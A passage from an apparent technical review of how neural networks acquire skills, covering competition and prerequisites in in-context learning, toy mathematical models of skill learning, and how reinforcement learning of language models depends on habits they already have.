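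$$L=(E_{\text{context}}+\mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}}+\alpha\sum_{i,j}(a_i d_j)^2$$

where the two errors are

$$E_{\text{context}}=\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i b_j c_k-a_i^* b_j^* c_k^*\big)^2,\qquad E_{\text{hybrid}}=\sum_{i,j,k}\big(d_i b_j c_k-d_i^* b_j^* c_k^*\big)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the i-th number in **a**, and each sum covers every way of taking one number from each vector. If any of a strategy's three vectors is zero, all its products are zero, just as a circuit fails when one of its parts is missing. The terms work as follows:

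- $E_{\text{context}}$ is the error of in-context learning, and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ is the error of the hybrid strategy. They multiply each other, so reducing either one lowers the loss.
- The constant μ makes the hybrid strategy better in the long run. Perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μ times the hybrid error, while a perfect hybrid strategy makes the whole product zero.
- The last term of L penalises having both **a** and **d**. It represents the conflict in the first layer, where a head can't attend fully to the previous character and to itself.
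- The vectors **b** and **c** appear in both errors and represent the shared second layer.

In the simulation, **a**, **b** and **c** each had 20 numbers and **d** had 160, which made **d** slower to learn. Both μ and α were 0.1. The in-context error dropped quickly, and after about 5,000 steps **a** was nearly correct. But the nonzero μ kept pushing the network somewhat to learn **d**. As **d** grew, the last term pushed **a** back to zero and the in-context error rose again. With μ set to zero, the network learned the faster strategy and kept it.

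The researchers built the shared parts, the conflict, the difference in speed and the eventual winner into the model, so the rise and fall is not strong evidence for it. A brief increase in the model's hybrid error as in-context learning formed is more persuasive, because the researchers found a similar increase when they looked again at the real transformer.

The model also implies that in-context learning should partly hold back the hybrid strategy. As the in-context error shrinks, so does the factor that multiplies the hybrid error, which weakens the gradient for **d**. When the researchers blocked in-context learning in the real network, they found little sign of this effect. The two findings could still be compatible, because in-context learning also helps train **b** and **c**, which may offset the delay.

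### Making in-context learning last

Judging by the toy model, in-context learning would persist if it worked as well as the hybrid strategy in the long run. In-context learning is weaker because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy matches a drawing to a label that never changes. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching example in each training prompt identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the hybrid strategy was as hard as before.

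In-context learning now formed and stayed, with accuracy on the flipped test approaching 100%. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and eight examples per prompt, where in-context learning showed no sign of declining. The comparison is less complete at this size because in-context learning had only partly faded when the ordinary 12-layer run ended.

The result supports the idea that a small difference in final performance determines which strategy lasts. But the changed data no longer required the network to recognise a new drawing of the same character. It only had to find an identical drawing, which is a narrower skill.

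### Other explanations for the rise and fall

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, explain the fading by competition alone. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can estimate a chain's probabilities from the sequence so far, which also works for new chains, or it can identify which training chain the sequence resembles and recall that chain's probabilities. Either method can use counts of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four algorithms.

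A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly. With 64 training chains, estimation from pairs dominated first, and after about 1,000 steps recall based on pairs slowly replaced it. Recall predicts the training chains better, so using it lowers the training loss. Weights fitted on the training chains also predicted the networks' decline on new chains. The weights always add up to one, so one algorithm's share can rise only if another's falls. The fit therefore shows which algorithm dominates the output, but it can't show whether that algorithm hindered another's growth.

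Studies have found conflicting effects of width. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that wider networks kept in-context learning longer. But when Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before estimation from pairs appeared. They suggest that a wider network memorises the chains faster. Depending on the task, extra width can apparently reduce the conflict between strategies or let the network learn one of them first.

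Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the change without referring to circuits. They treat training as if it were weighing evidence for two predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that works for any task of the same kind. After N training steps on D different tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

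$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and the last term measures how much more complex it is, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the network's outputs, and are unrelated to the constants in the toy model. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the simpler, general predictor prevails. The evidence for memorising then accumulates until η passes zero, which happens at

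$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would make the general strategy last four times as long. The researchers did find that its lifetime grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. With only three fitted constants per setting, their equation very closely matched the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task.

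This explains why a general strategy can come first and then fade, but not why in-context learning stalled when Singh and colleagues made memory useless by randomising the labels. In-context learning was then the only strategy that lowered the loss, so the evidence should have favoured it from the start. The equation compares predictors that the network can already use. It doesn't cover how long the network takes to build one, which shared parts may affect.

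Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits in the Markov-chain task. The general strategy used an induction head. The pair-based memorising strategy used what they call a task recognition head, which averaged information about neighbouring symbols into a summary of the chain. The last feed-forward layer used this summary to recall the chain's probabilities. When they copied the summary from one sequence into another, the network made predictions for the wrong chain.

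In Gibson and colleagues' network, the first layer attends to the previous symbol under both strategies, while the second attention layer changes from matching to averaging. In Singh and colleagues' network, the first layer changed and the second stayed much the same. Strategies may therefore often share parts, but which parts they share depends on the task and architecture. Gibson and colleagues did not test whether the shared first layer helps either strategy to form.

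One set of experiments changed how quickly networks learned each strategy. Without these changes, networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them and never formed an induction head. Near 94, networks formed one with some random seeds but not others. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the current chain, raised it about tenfold. Slowing the circuit did not change the architecture, so the outcome must depend on timing as well as on what the network can represent. This is stronger evidence of competition than a fitted average of algorithms.

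Above that threshold, the general strategy came first and later gave way to memorisation. It lasted for a time proportional to $(K^*-K)^{-2}$, where K is the number of chains and K* is about 7,000. By this formula, it would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. Gibson and colleagues infer that beyond K* the network lacks the capacity to memorise, so the general strategy is permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues instead observed a slow drift towards memorisation even with many tasks, and their equation has no fixed capacity limit. This disagreement is hard to resolve with finite training runs, because a very slow decline looks like persistence.

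Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the rise and fall of in-context learning requires competing circuits. They studied kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. These machines learn no internal features, so they have no circuits that could compete. The task was to infer a linear rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input.

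As the amount of training data grew, the machines first got better at rules they had not seen, and then their predictions moved towards the memorised ones. Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is approximately the memorising solution with only its lower-degree terms. A machine learns those terms first and adds the others later, so on this view generalising is a stage on the way to memorising. They checked the theory in experiments with up to 50,000 samples and calculated its predictions for up to a trillion.

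They also tested transformers, where making the set of training tasks statistically simpler, without changing the number of tasks, considerably delayed memorisation, as the theory predicts. The kernel result means that a rise and fall in accuracy is not, by itself, evidence that two circuits compete. But kernel machines can't show what happens inside a transformer, and Singh and colleagues' layer swaps remain direct evidence of a change in mechanism there.

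### Models trained on ordinary text

All the experiments so far used artificial data. In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had documented the fading in large language models. They suggested that natural language delays it, because text contains very many different words, most of them rare.

Results from later studies of language models are less orderly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models. Copying a label that occurred repeatedly in the prompt worked from the earliest checkpoint. Retrieving a label that occurred only once, by matching its class to the query, appeared last. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this after 630 billion training tokens and still could after 3.9 trillion. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned it. Each test had only 30 prompts.

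Wen and colleagues used a test similar to the flipped one. Their prompts labelled positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, then asked for the label of a new review. During training, OLMo3 models switched repeatedly between following the prompt and giving the usual label, while their accuracy with ordinary labels remained stable. Larger models followed the prompt more often. Checkpoints that followed the prompt on one set of film reviews often didn't on another, and the correlation between two standard sets was only 0.43. The repeated switching is consistent with competition between strategies, but not with a single shift from context to memory.

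Abilities stored in the weights can fade, as in-context learning can. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a model learned and then lost language rules within one training run, even though the kind of text stayed the same and examples of the rules kept appearing.

Language models learn to copy from the prompt before they learn more demanding ways to use it. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up grammars. One prompt defined the endings "-or" for big and "-nak" for many, showed "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asked for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

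In OLMo-2-7B, the nearest example initially influenced the choice between these answers more than the word "many" did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the missing form without being given options at about 3.6 trillion. In most other models that learned the task, influence also shifted before accuracy improved. But when a model was fine-tuned directly on the task, accuracy improved at the same time as the shift or even before it, so the early shift is not a prerequisite in every kind of training.

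Yang and colleagues also tested whether copying prevents a model from using the better strategy. In a model with 360 million parameters, they penalised ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the right form, which suggests that copying was not the main obstacle in this small model. Training on documents that defined endings and then asked for new combinations taught models to produce the missing forms.

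## Mathematical models of dependency and competition

Experiments on learning order and on competing strategies are hard to interpret because different causes can produce similar learning curves. In a mathematical model, the theorist chooses which relations to include and can then calculate the resulting curves.

### Skills that do not interact

The model in Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, contains neither dependency nor competition. It treats a network's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which the network either has or lacks. The k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the training examples given by

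$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant. If every skill removes the same amount of loss from the examples that use it, a network with the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. A smooth overall loss can therefore be the sum of many sudden steps. One version of the model also assumes that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$.

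Suppose 60% of examples use one skill, 30% use another and 10% use a third, and that a skill used in every example would take 600 steps to learn. The three skills then take 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 steps. They are learned in the same order in every run, although none of them affects the others.

A researcher could test this model against the alternatives by removing the most common skill's examples and checking whether the network still learns the other two skills in 2,000 and 6,000 steps. Each batch has to contain the same number of examples of those two skills as before. If the researcher fills the gap with more of the remaining data, the two skills make up 75% and 25% of each batch, and the network learns them in only 800 and 2,400 steps. The speedup would come entirely from the extra examples in each batch, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the skills had been competing.

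Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity to match their assumptions. Each input has 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network must compute the parity of three specific bits, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

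The subtasks are independent by design, so this shows that independent skills can produce such curves, but not that the skills behind language are independent. In Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The mathematical model can explain this only by assuming that several skills contribute to one prediction.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the learning curve of each skill for the same task. Their model already contains the right parity functions and has to learn only how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill k is a product of two trainable numbers, $a_k b_k$, which stand for two layers of a network. Growth in either number speeds up the other. If $r_k$ is the strength as a fraction of its final value, then

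$$r_k(T)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{r_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-c\,p_k T}}$$

where T is training time and c combines the learning rate with other constants. A skill that starts at 0.1% of full strength spends over half the time it takes to reach 90% below 10%. It looks as though it is waiting for something, but no other skill appears in the formula.

Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill. The formula then predicted when a two-layer network trained on five skills would begin to acquire each of them. With α = 0.6, the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The real network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill, because several neurons contributed to it at different speeds.

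The formula works surprisingly well, given that a real network has to discover the parity functions using weights that all the skills share. Nam and colleagues suggest that when frequencies are very unequal, the network learns the skills at such different times that they hardly interact.

### The domino effect

The assumption that learning time is proportional to $1/p$ can fail even for two unrelated skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than the predicted ten times. Performance on the rare task began to improve rapidly just after the network finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect and identify two causes, unequal frequency and compositional dependency.

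One experiment demonstrated dependency with three equally common tasks on 32 bits. One task asked for the parity of bits 1 and 2, another for the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the last for the parity of all four. Progress on the four-bit task began right after the network had mastered both two-bit tasks. But four-bit parity is harder and gives a weaker gradient at first, so it might have come later anyway. A control experiment replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard and just as common. The network learned this task much later than the original four-bit task, so the two-bit tasks must help with the original.

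In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested dependency by removing the simpler tasks. Their composite task was the parity of 16 bits, which combines four simpler tasks, each the parity of four bits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone did, even though composites made up only a fifth of the examples in the five-task training. The simpler tasks therefore meet the counterfactual definition of a prerequisite within that training budget.

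It is less clear how the simpler tasks help. A network with two hidden layers could compute the four small parities in the first and combine them in the second, but 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite. The simpler tasks may help partly by identifying which 16 of the 64 input bits matter. A useful control would replace the simpler tasks with ones that only require copying each relevant bit.

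### Why unrelated skills can delay each other

To explain the domino effect between unrelated tasks, Liu and colleagues proposed three models, each simpler than the last. The Geometry model represents a network as a point θ in a space with one dimension per weight. Each skill i has a direction $\mathbf{t}_i$, and the skill's level is how far the network has moved in that direction from its starting point $\theta_0$:

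$$s_i=(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\mathbf{t}_i,\qquad \ell=\sum_i p_i\,(1-s_i)^2$$

If the skills' directions are at right angles, progress on one skill doesn't change the others. Under plain gradient descent, the skills then develop independently, and a skill half as common as another takes about twice as long to learn.

The result changes with SignGD, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose the common skill pulls a weight upwards with strength 0.9 and the rare one pulls it downwards with strength 0.1. The total is 0.8 upwards, so the weight moves up by the full step and the rare skill has no influence. This happens for nearly every weight until the network has almost mastered the common skill and that skill's gradient shrinks. The rare skill then takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is.

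Adam, a more widely used optimiser, behaves somewhere between the two. In the Geometry model it did not reliably produce the domino effect, although Liu and colleagues had seen the effect in a real network trained with Adam.

When there are more skills than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so a step that improves one skill may damage another. In simulations with 10 dimensions and up to 100 skills, some skills never developed and others ended up worse than guessing. This competition for capacity continues even after the network masters the common skills, whereas competition for the next update ends at that point.

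The Resource model drops the weights and keeps only the share of each update that a skill receives. Let $u_i=1-s_i$ be the part of skill i still to learn. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}$$

where η is the overall learning speed and $N_0$ represents wasted updates. Skills affect one another only through the sum in the denominator. The ecological equations fitted to circles in modular addition had hundreds of free coefficients, whereas this one has a single constant to fit, $N_0$.

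### Competition that looks like a prerequisite

If two skills have frequencies 0.99 and 0.01 and no updates are wasted, the equation implies that $u_2=u_1^{1/99}$ throughout training. Times in the table are in units of how long one skill would take to learn alone.

| Time | Common skill | Rare skill | Rare skill if the common one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 3% | 100% |
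| 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that removing the common skill halves the time the rare one takes to appear, so the two compete by the counterfactual definition. The two middle columns alone would wrongly suggest that the common skill is a prerequisite for the rare one.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights between tasks without removing a skill. They trained networks to square two numbers, x and y, where y was 0 in 99% of the examples. Across 100 random seeds, ordinary networks clearly learned to square x before y. Networks with separate weights for the two tasks did not show this order. Nonzero values of y were equally rare in both cases, so their rarity alone can't explain the delay in ordinary networks.

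The same equation can include a dependency. For a skill that requires skills 1 and 2, Liu and colleagues multiply its learning speed by

$$B=(1-u_1)^\gamma(1-u_2)^\gamma$$

This factor, B, is 0 when either prerequisite is entirely missing and 1 when the network has mastered both. But the paper gives the exponent γ as 0.01, which makes B about 0.91 when each prerequisite is only 1% learned, so B would hardly hold the third skill back. A strict prerequisite needs a large exponent. The paper's fitted curves for the parity experiment are also weak evidence for the model. The fit to the control task uses an effective frequency of 0.0045 until step 2,000 and 0.08 afterward, although the task's real frequency never changed.

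The Domino model is the extreme case in which nothing is wasted and each skill is far more common than the next. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same time $t_0$. Numbering the skills from 0,

$$s_n(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le nt_0\\ t/t_0-n & nt_0<t\le(n+1)t_0\\ 1 & t>(n+1)t_0\end{cases}$$

In the Domino model, learning n skills takes time proportional to n, whereas learning independent skills takes time proportional to $n^{\alpha+1}$. The loss should therefore fall faster in the Domino model. With α = 0.4, the excess loss after T steps is proportional to $T^{-0.4}$ in the Domino model and about $T^{-0.29}$ with independent skills. Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on multitask sparse parity with different settings of Adam. With the best settings, the measured exponents tended to lie between the two predictions, so neither model is quite right even for a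 task with independent skills.

### Graphs of skills

Other models assume dependency from the start. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) arranges skills in levels. A language model learns concepts from texts, and acquires a skill once it has learned at least one concept associated with that skill and acquired all of the skill's prerequisites on the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked if they occur together often enough in the training data and the language model has the prerequisites of both. The language model can then combine any two skills joined by a chain of links.

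If each skill has d links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

$$\gamma=1-e^{-d\gamma}$$

When d is below 1, the only solution is γ = 0, so there is no large group. When d is above 1, a large group appears and grows quickly. A link between two skills requires the prerequisites of both. If each skill has σ prerequisites and a share $\gamma_{\text{below}}$ of the lower level is in that level's large group, the chance of a link is multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{below}}^{2\sigma}$.

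Suppose each skill on the upper level has three prerequisites and would average three links if no prerequisites were missing. When the lower group contains 80% of its level, the average falls to 3 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.8 links, and the upper level has no large group. At 90%, the average is about 1.6 links, and the large group contains 64% of the upper level. A modest improvement in basic skills can therefore make many advanced combinations possible at once.

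Nayak and Varshney also show that accuracy should level off and then rise again if a task needs skills from widely separated levels. They simulated these curves but did not compare them with measurements of particular skills. Independent skills with widely separated frequencies could produce the same plateaus. A better test would be to remove some basic skills from the training data and see whether many combinations on the next level disappear together. The model also leaves out training time, so it describes what changes as models and data sets grow, not the order in which skills are learned within a run.

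### A percolation experiment

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, combined a graph model with an experiment. They trained a small GPT-style transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together (a man can walk but a telephone can't). The language had 900 entities, such as men and telephones, and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Most of the training was on writing valid sentences, and the rest was on putting scrambled words in order and writing sentences that contained given words.

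The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, just as its grammar first peaked, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Soon afterwards, it got better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words, but mainly when the sentences needed only these two kinds of knowledge. Its performance on sentences that described an entity, such as "the fire was large", improved later, when it began to learn which descriptions suit which entities.

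This match between a rule and the sentences that use it is better evidence of dependency than order alone. Lubana and colleagues also varied the number of descriptive properties. Adding properties delayed learning of the descriptive rules and the unscrambling of descriptive sentences, but had essentially no effect on the other rules or on sentences that needed only those other rules. The delay fits a dependency, although a larger vocabulary could also make unscrambling harder directly. Withholding the descriptive rules while leaving the vocabulary unchanged would distinguish between the two explanations.

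Percolation theory, which studies when a network of random links becomes connected, predicts how long the delay should be. Draw a link between an entity and a property whenever a training sentence pairs them. If men walk, lawyers walk and men can be tall, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "tall", and a network could infer that a lawyer can be tall without seeing an example. With few links, the chains are short and isolated. A large connected group appears when the number of links reaches about

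$$\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$$

where |E| and |K| are the numbers of entities and properties. For one class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

The transition should therefore come twice as late with four times as many properties. The descriptive rules followed this square-root law, but the point at which the transformer began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew as $|K|^{3/2}$, so four times as many properties would make it eight times as late. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. If the descriptive rules were the only bottleneck for unscrambling, the two delays should have grown at the same rate. Unscrambling may still depend on the rules, but something else must also slow it down.

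### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

In the Resource model, the rare skill begins to develop once the common one is finished. But when two competing skills both provide an answer to the same examples, finishing one can prevent the other from ever starting.

Suppose a network has to put pictures into two classes and can use two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It computes a score $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and turns it into a probability σ(z) for the right class. With the usual loss, −ln σ(z), the gradient for the second weight is

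$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=-\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,x_2$$

At the start, the probability and the factor in brackets are both 0.5. If the first feature alone raises the probability to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, so the second feature's gradient becomes 50 times smaller even though the feature is as informative as before. The same thing happens in the toy model of coopetition, where good in-context learning weakens the gradient for the hybrid strategy.

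*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved, for a simplified network, that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones, and named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

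The comparison comes close to a counterfactual test of competition, because the network learned the second feature only when the first was not enough. However, shifting the points also changes how much the network can gain from the second feature. A cleaner test would keep the points where they are and hold the weights for the horizontal coordinate at zero.

Gradient starvation explains why a network that has learned one feature may not learn a second, but not which feature it learns first. That depends partly on how frequent and how simple each feature is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which several features each predicted the class perfectly. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the trained networks to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones did not hurt their performance. This shows which feature the finished networks used.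 Testing whether the simple feature had kept them from learning the complex ones requires training with the simple feature scrambled from the start.

### Races between pathways

Two parts of a network can also compete to produce the same output. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks with several pathways from input to output, some used for one kind of input and others for many kinds. A shared pathway receives gradients from more examples, so its weights grow faster. Once it gives the right outputs, little error remains for the other pathways to reduce.

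A faster-growing pathway gains a larger lead when the starting weights are smaller. Suppose a shared pathway and a private one both start at 0.1% of full strength and grow exponentially, the shared one four times as fast. When the shared pathway reaches full strength, the private one is still at 0.6%. If both start at 10%, the private one has reached 18% by then.

Saxe and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights in a larger network. When the weights started small, the loss fell in stages, and the network developed a shared representation that worked for combinations of inputs and outputs it had never trained on. When they started large, the network learned the training combinations equally well but failed on new ones. This supports the race account, although the size of the starting weights affects more than the race. Holding the shared pathway at zero and checking whether the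 private pathways then grow would test the competition directly.

### From simple solutions to complex ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a more general reason why networks learn simple solutions first. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, but moving in some directions would still reduce the loss. Training slows near a saddle, then speeds up as the network leaves it for the next. At each stage, the network behaves like one with fewer units, and the next stage brings more units into use. A simple solution is one that needs only a few units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that scan an image) or attention heads.

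As with other learning orders, this sequence alone doesn't show that the network needed the simple solution to find the complex one.

Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, analyse a case where removing the simple part of a task should make the complex part much slower to learn. Suppose the inputs are d random numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. The network can find $x_1$ from the first term, then needs only one new input for each later term. If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, it has to find all three inputs at once. They call the largest number of inputs that it must find together the leap, which is 1 for the first target and 3 for the second. Their conjecture is that learning time grows roughly as

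$$d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$$

With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 10,000 for the first target and 1,000,000 for the second. Learning is much slower without the simpler terms, so they are prerequisites in the weaker sense. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning some functions, under restrictions on how training proceeds. The 16-bit parity experiment shows the same kind of effect in ordinarily trained networks, though it was not designed to test the formula.

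### Combining frequency with prerequisites

In many of these models, either frequency or prerequisites determine the order of learning. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two. If I is the set of skills that a network already has, the time to learn a new skill q is approximately

$$T_q(I)\propto\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

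where $p_q$ is the skill's frequency and $\kappa_q(I)$ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. A helpful earlier skill lowers κ.

Suppose a parent skill has difficulty 2, and a child skill has difficulty 8 on its own but 1 once the parent has been learned. If the child is 1.1 times as common as the parent, learning it directly takes 7.3 units of time, while the parent takes 2, so the parent is learned first. If the child is five times as common, learning it directly takes 1.6 units, so the child is learned first.

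Minniti and colleagues found this reversal in parity tasks where the answer to each child task used the answer to its parent. At a ratio of 1.1, networks learned the parents first. At a ratio of 5, they learned most of the children first, and a direct solution fitted the loss curve better than one that built on the parents. The tasks were the same in both cases, so whether the parent tasks were useful steps depended on the data mixture. The result comes from three seeds.

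They also tried to recover separate skills from the training history of a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words. Their method grouped predictions that improved at the same time and found 13 candidate units. In a finer breakdown into 22 units, the later ones tended to be less common, as the theory predicts, but the measure of difficulty was only a rough substitute for κ. They have not yet applied the method to natural language.

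Liu and colleagues say the ultimate goal of such work is to infer the dependencies and frequencies from learning curves. The example of the common and rare skills suggests that inferring them would also require data from runs in which researchers removed or supplied individual skills.

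## Prerequisites and trade-offs in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Trained language models are convenient for experiments that remove or add a skill, because they already have many abilities and further training takes comparatively little compute. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers choose the examples, so they can introduce behaviour that a model never shows by itself. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses only the model's own scored answers.

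GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, collects several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with their average. If all the answers fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose a model tries each problem eight times and can succeed only with a certain strategy. If it uses the strategy in 1% of its answers, the chance that at least one of the eight will contain it is 7.7%, compared with 0.08% if it uses the strategy in 0.01% of its answers. So in practice, reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already shows often enough to earn a reward. This limit isn't absolute, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and strengthening one answer can make similar answers more likely through the weights they share.

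### Habits that a model needs beforehand

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared how two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded to the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

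Qwen's improvement began around step 30, when its answers also became much longer. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed them more often than the small one, but still did little backtracking.

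The two model families differ in many ways, so comparing them can't by itself show that the habits mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore "primed" the models before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen habits. They also used two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with meaningless tokens matching the length of the real reasoning.

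| Model and priming | Countdown score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no priming | About 60% |
| Llama, no priming | About 30% |
| Llama, empty or filler reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Llama, all four habits | At least matched Qwen |
| Llama, all four habits, only wrong solutions | Same as with the ordinary habit set |

The filler control shows that longer answers alone were not enough, and the last row shows that Llama didn't need to see correct solutions. The habits are prerequisites in the weaker sense of the counterfactual definition, since Llama made some progress without them. In a rough removal test, priming Qwen with empty reasoning made it stop using the habits and harmed its later learning, but the priming also trained Qwen to answer without any reasoning.

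It is less clear which habits are necessary. All five sets of habit examples included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether checking or subgoals would have helped without it. Backtracking is also almost part of the task. If one attempt at a Countdown problem succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts within a single answer succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Late in training, Qwen did much the same thing, trying one combination after another without commenting on them. A model that never starts again can't gain from longer answers in this way.

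Priming on Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to the game, so Gandhi and colleagues trained two copies of Llama further on mathematical web pages, which another model had rewritten as questions, reasoning and answers. One copy was trained on 8.3 million tokens rich in the four habits, and the other on a control set of the same size and format that contained few of them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little.

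### Combining skills the model already has

A model may have two skills without being able to use one on the result of the other. For example, it may be able to reverse a word and to double every letter in a word, but fail when asked to double the letters and then reverse the result. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

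*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case where basic skills were not enough for reinforcement learning to help. The problems came from a finite field, a number system that wraps around like a clock but also allows division. Each problem was a chain of smaller ones, with the result of each part used in the next. The researchers first fine-tuned a model and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning produced substantial gains if the fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, but none if the data included no chains, even though the model could do the individual parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

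The difficulty of earning a first reward may explain some of the disagreement. A model that almost never carries a result from one part to the next will rarely solve a three-part chain, so reinforcement learning has few successes to strengthen. Adding a few two-part chains to the fine-tuning data could make chaining common enough to earn rewards. Starting reinforcement learning on two-part chains, with no chains in the fine-tuning data, would test this explanation.

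Results in mathematics also suggest that training skills separately often doesn't teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual skills after reinforcement learning on them, but almost always failed problems that required two of those skills together. The exceptions involved conceptually close skills that training had strengthened sufficiently.

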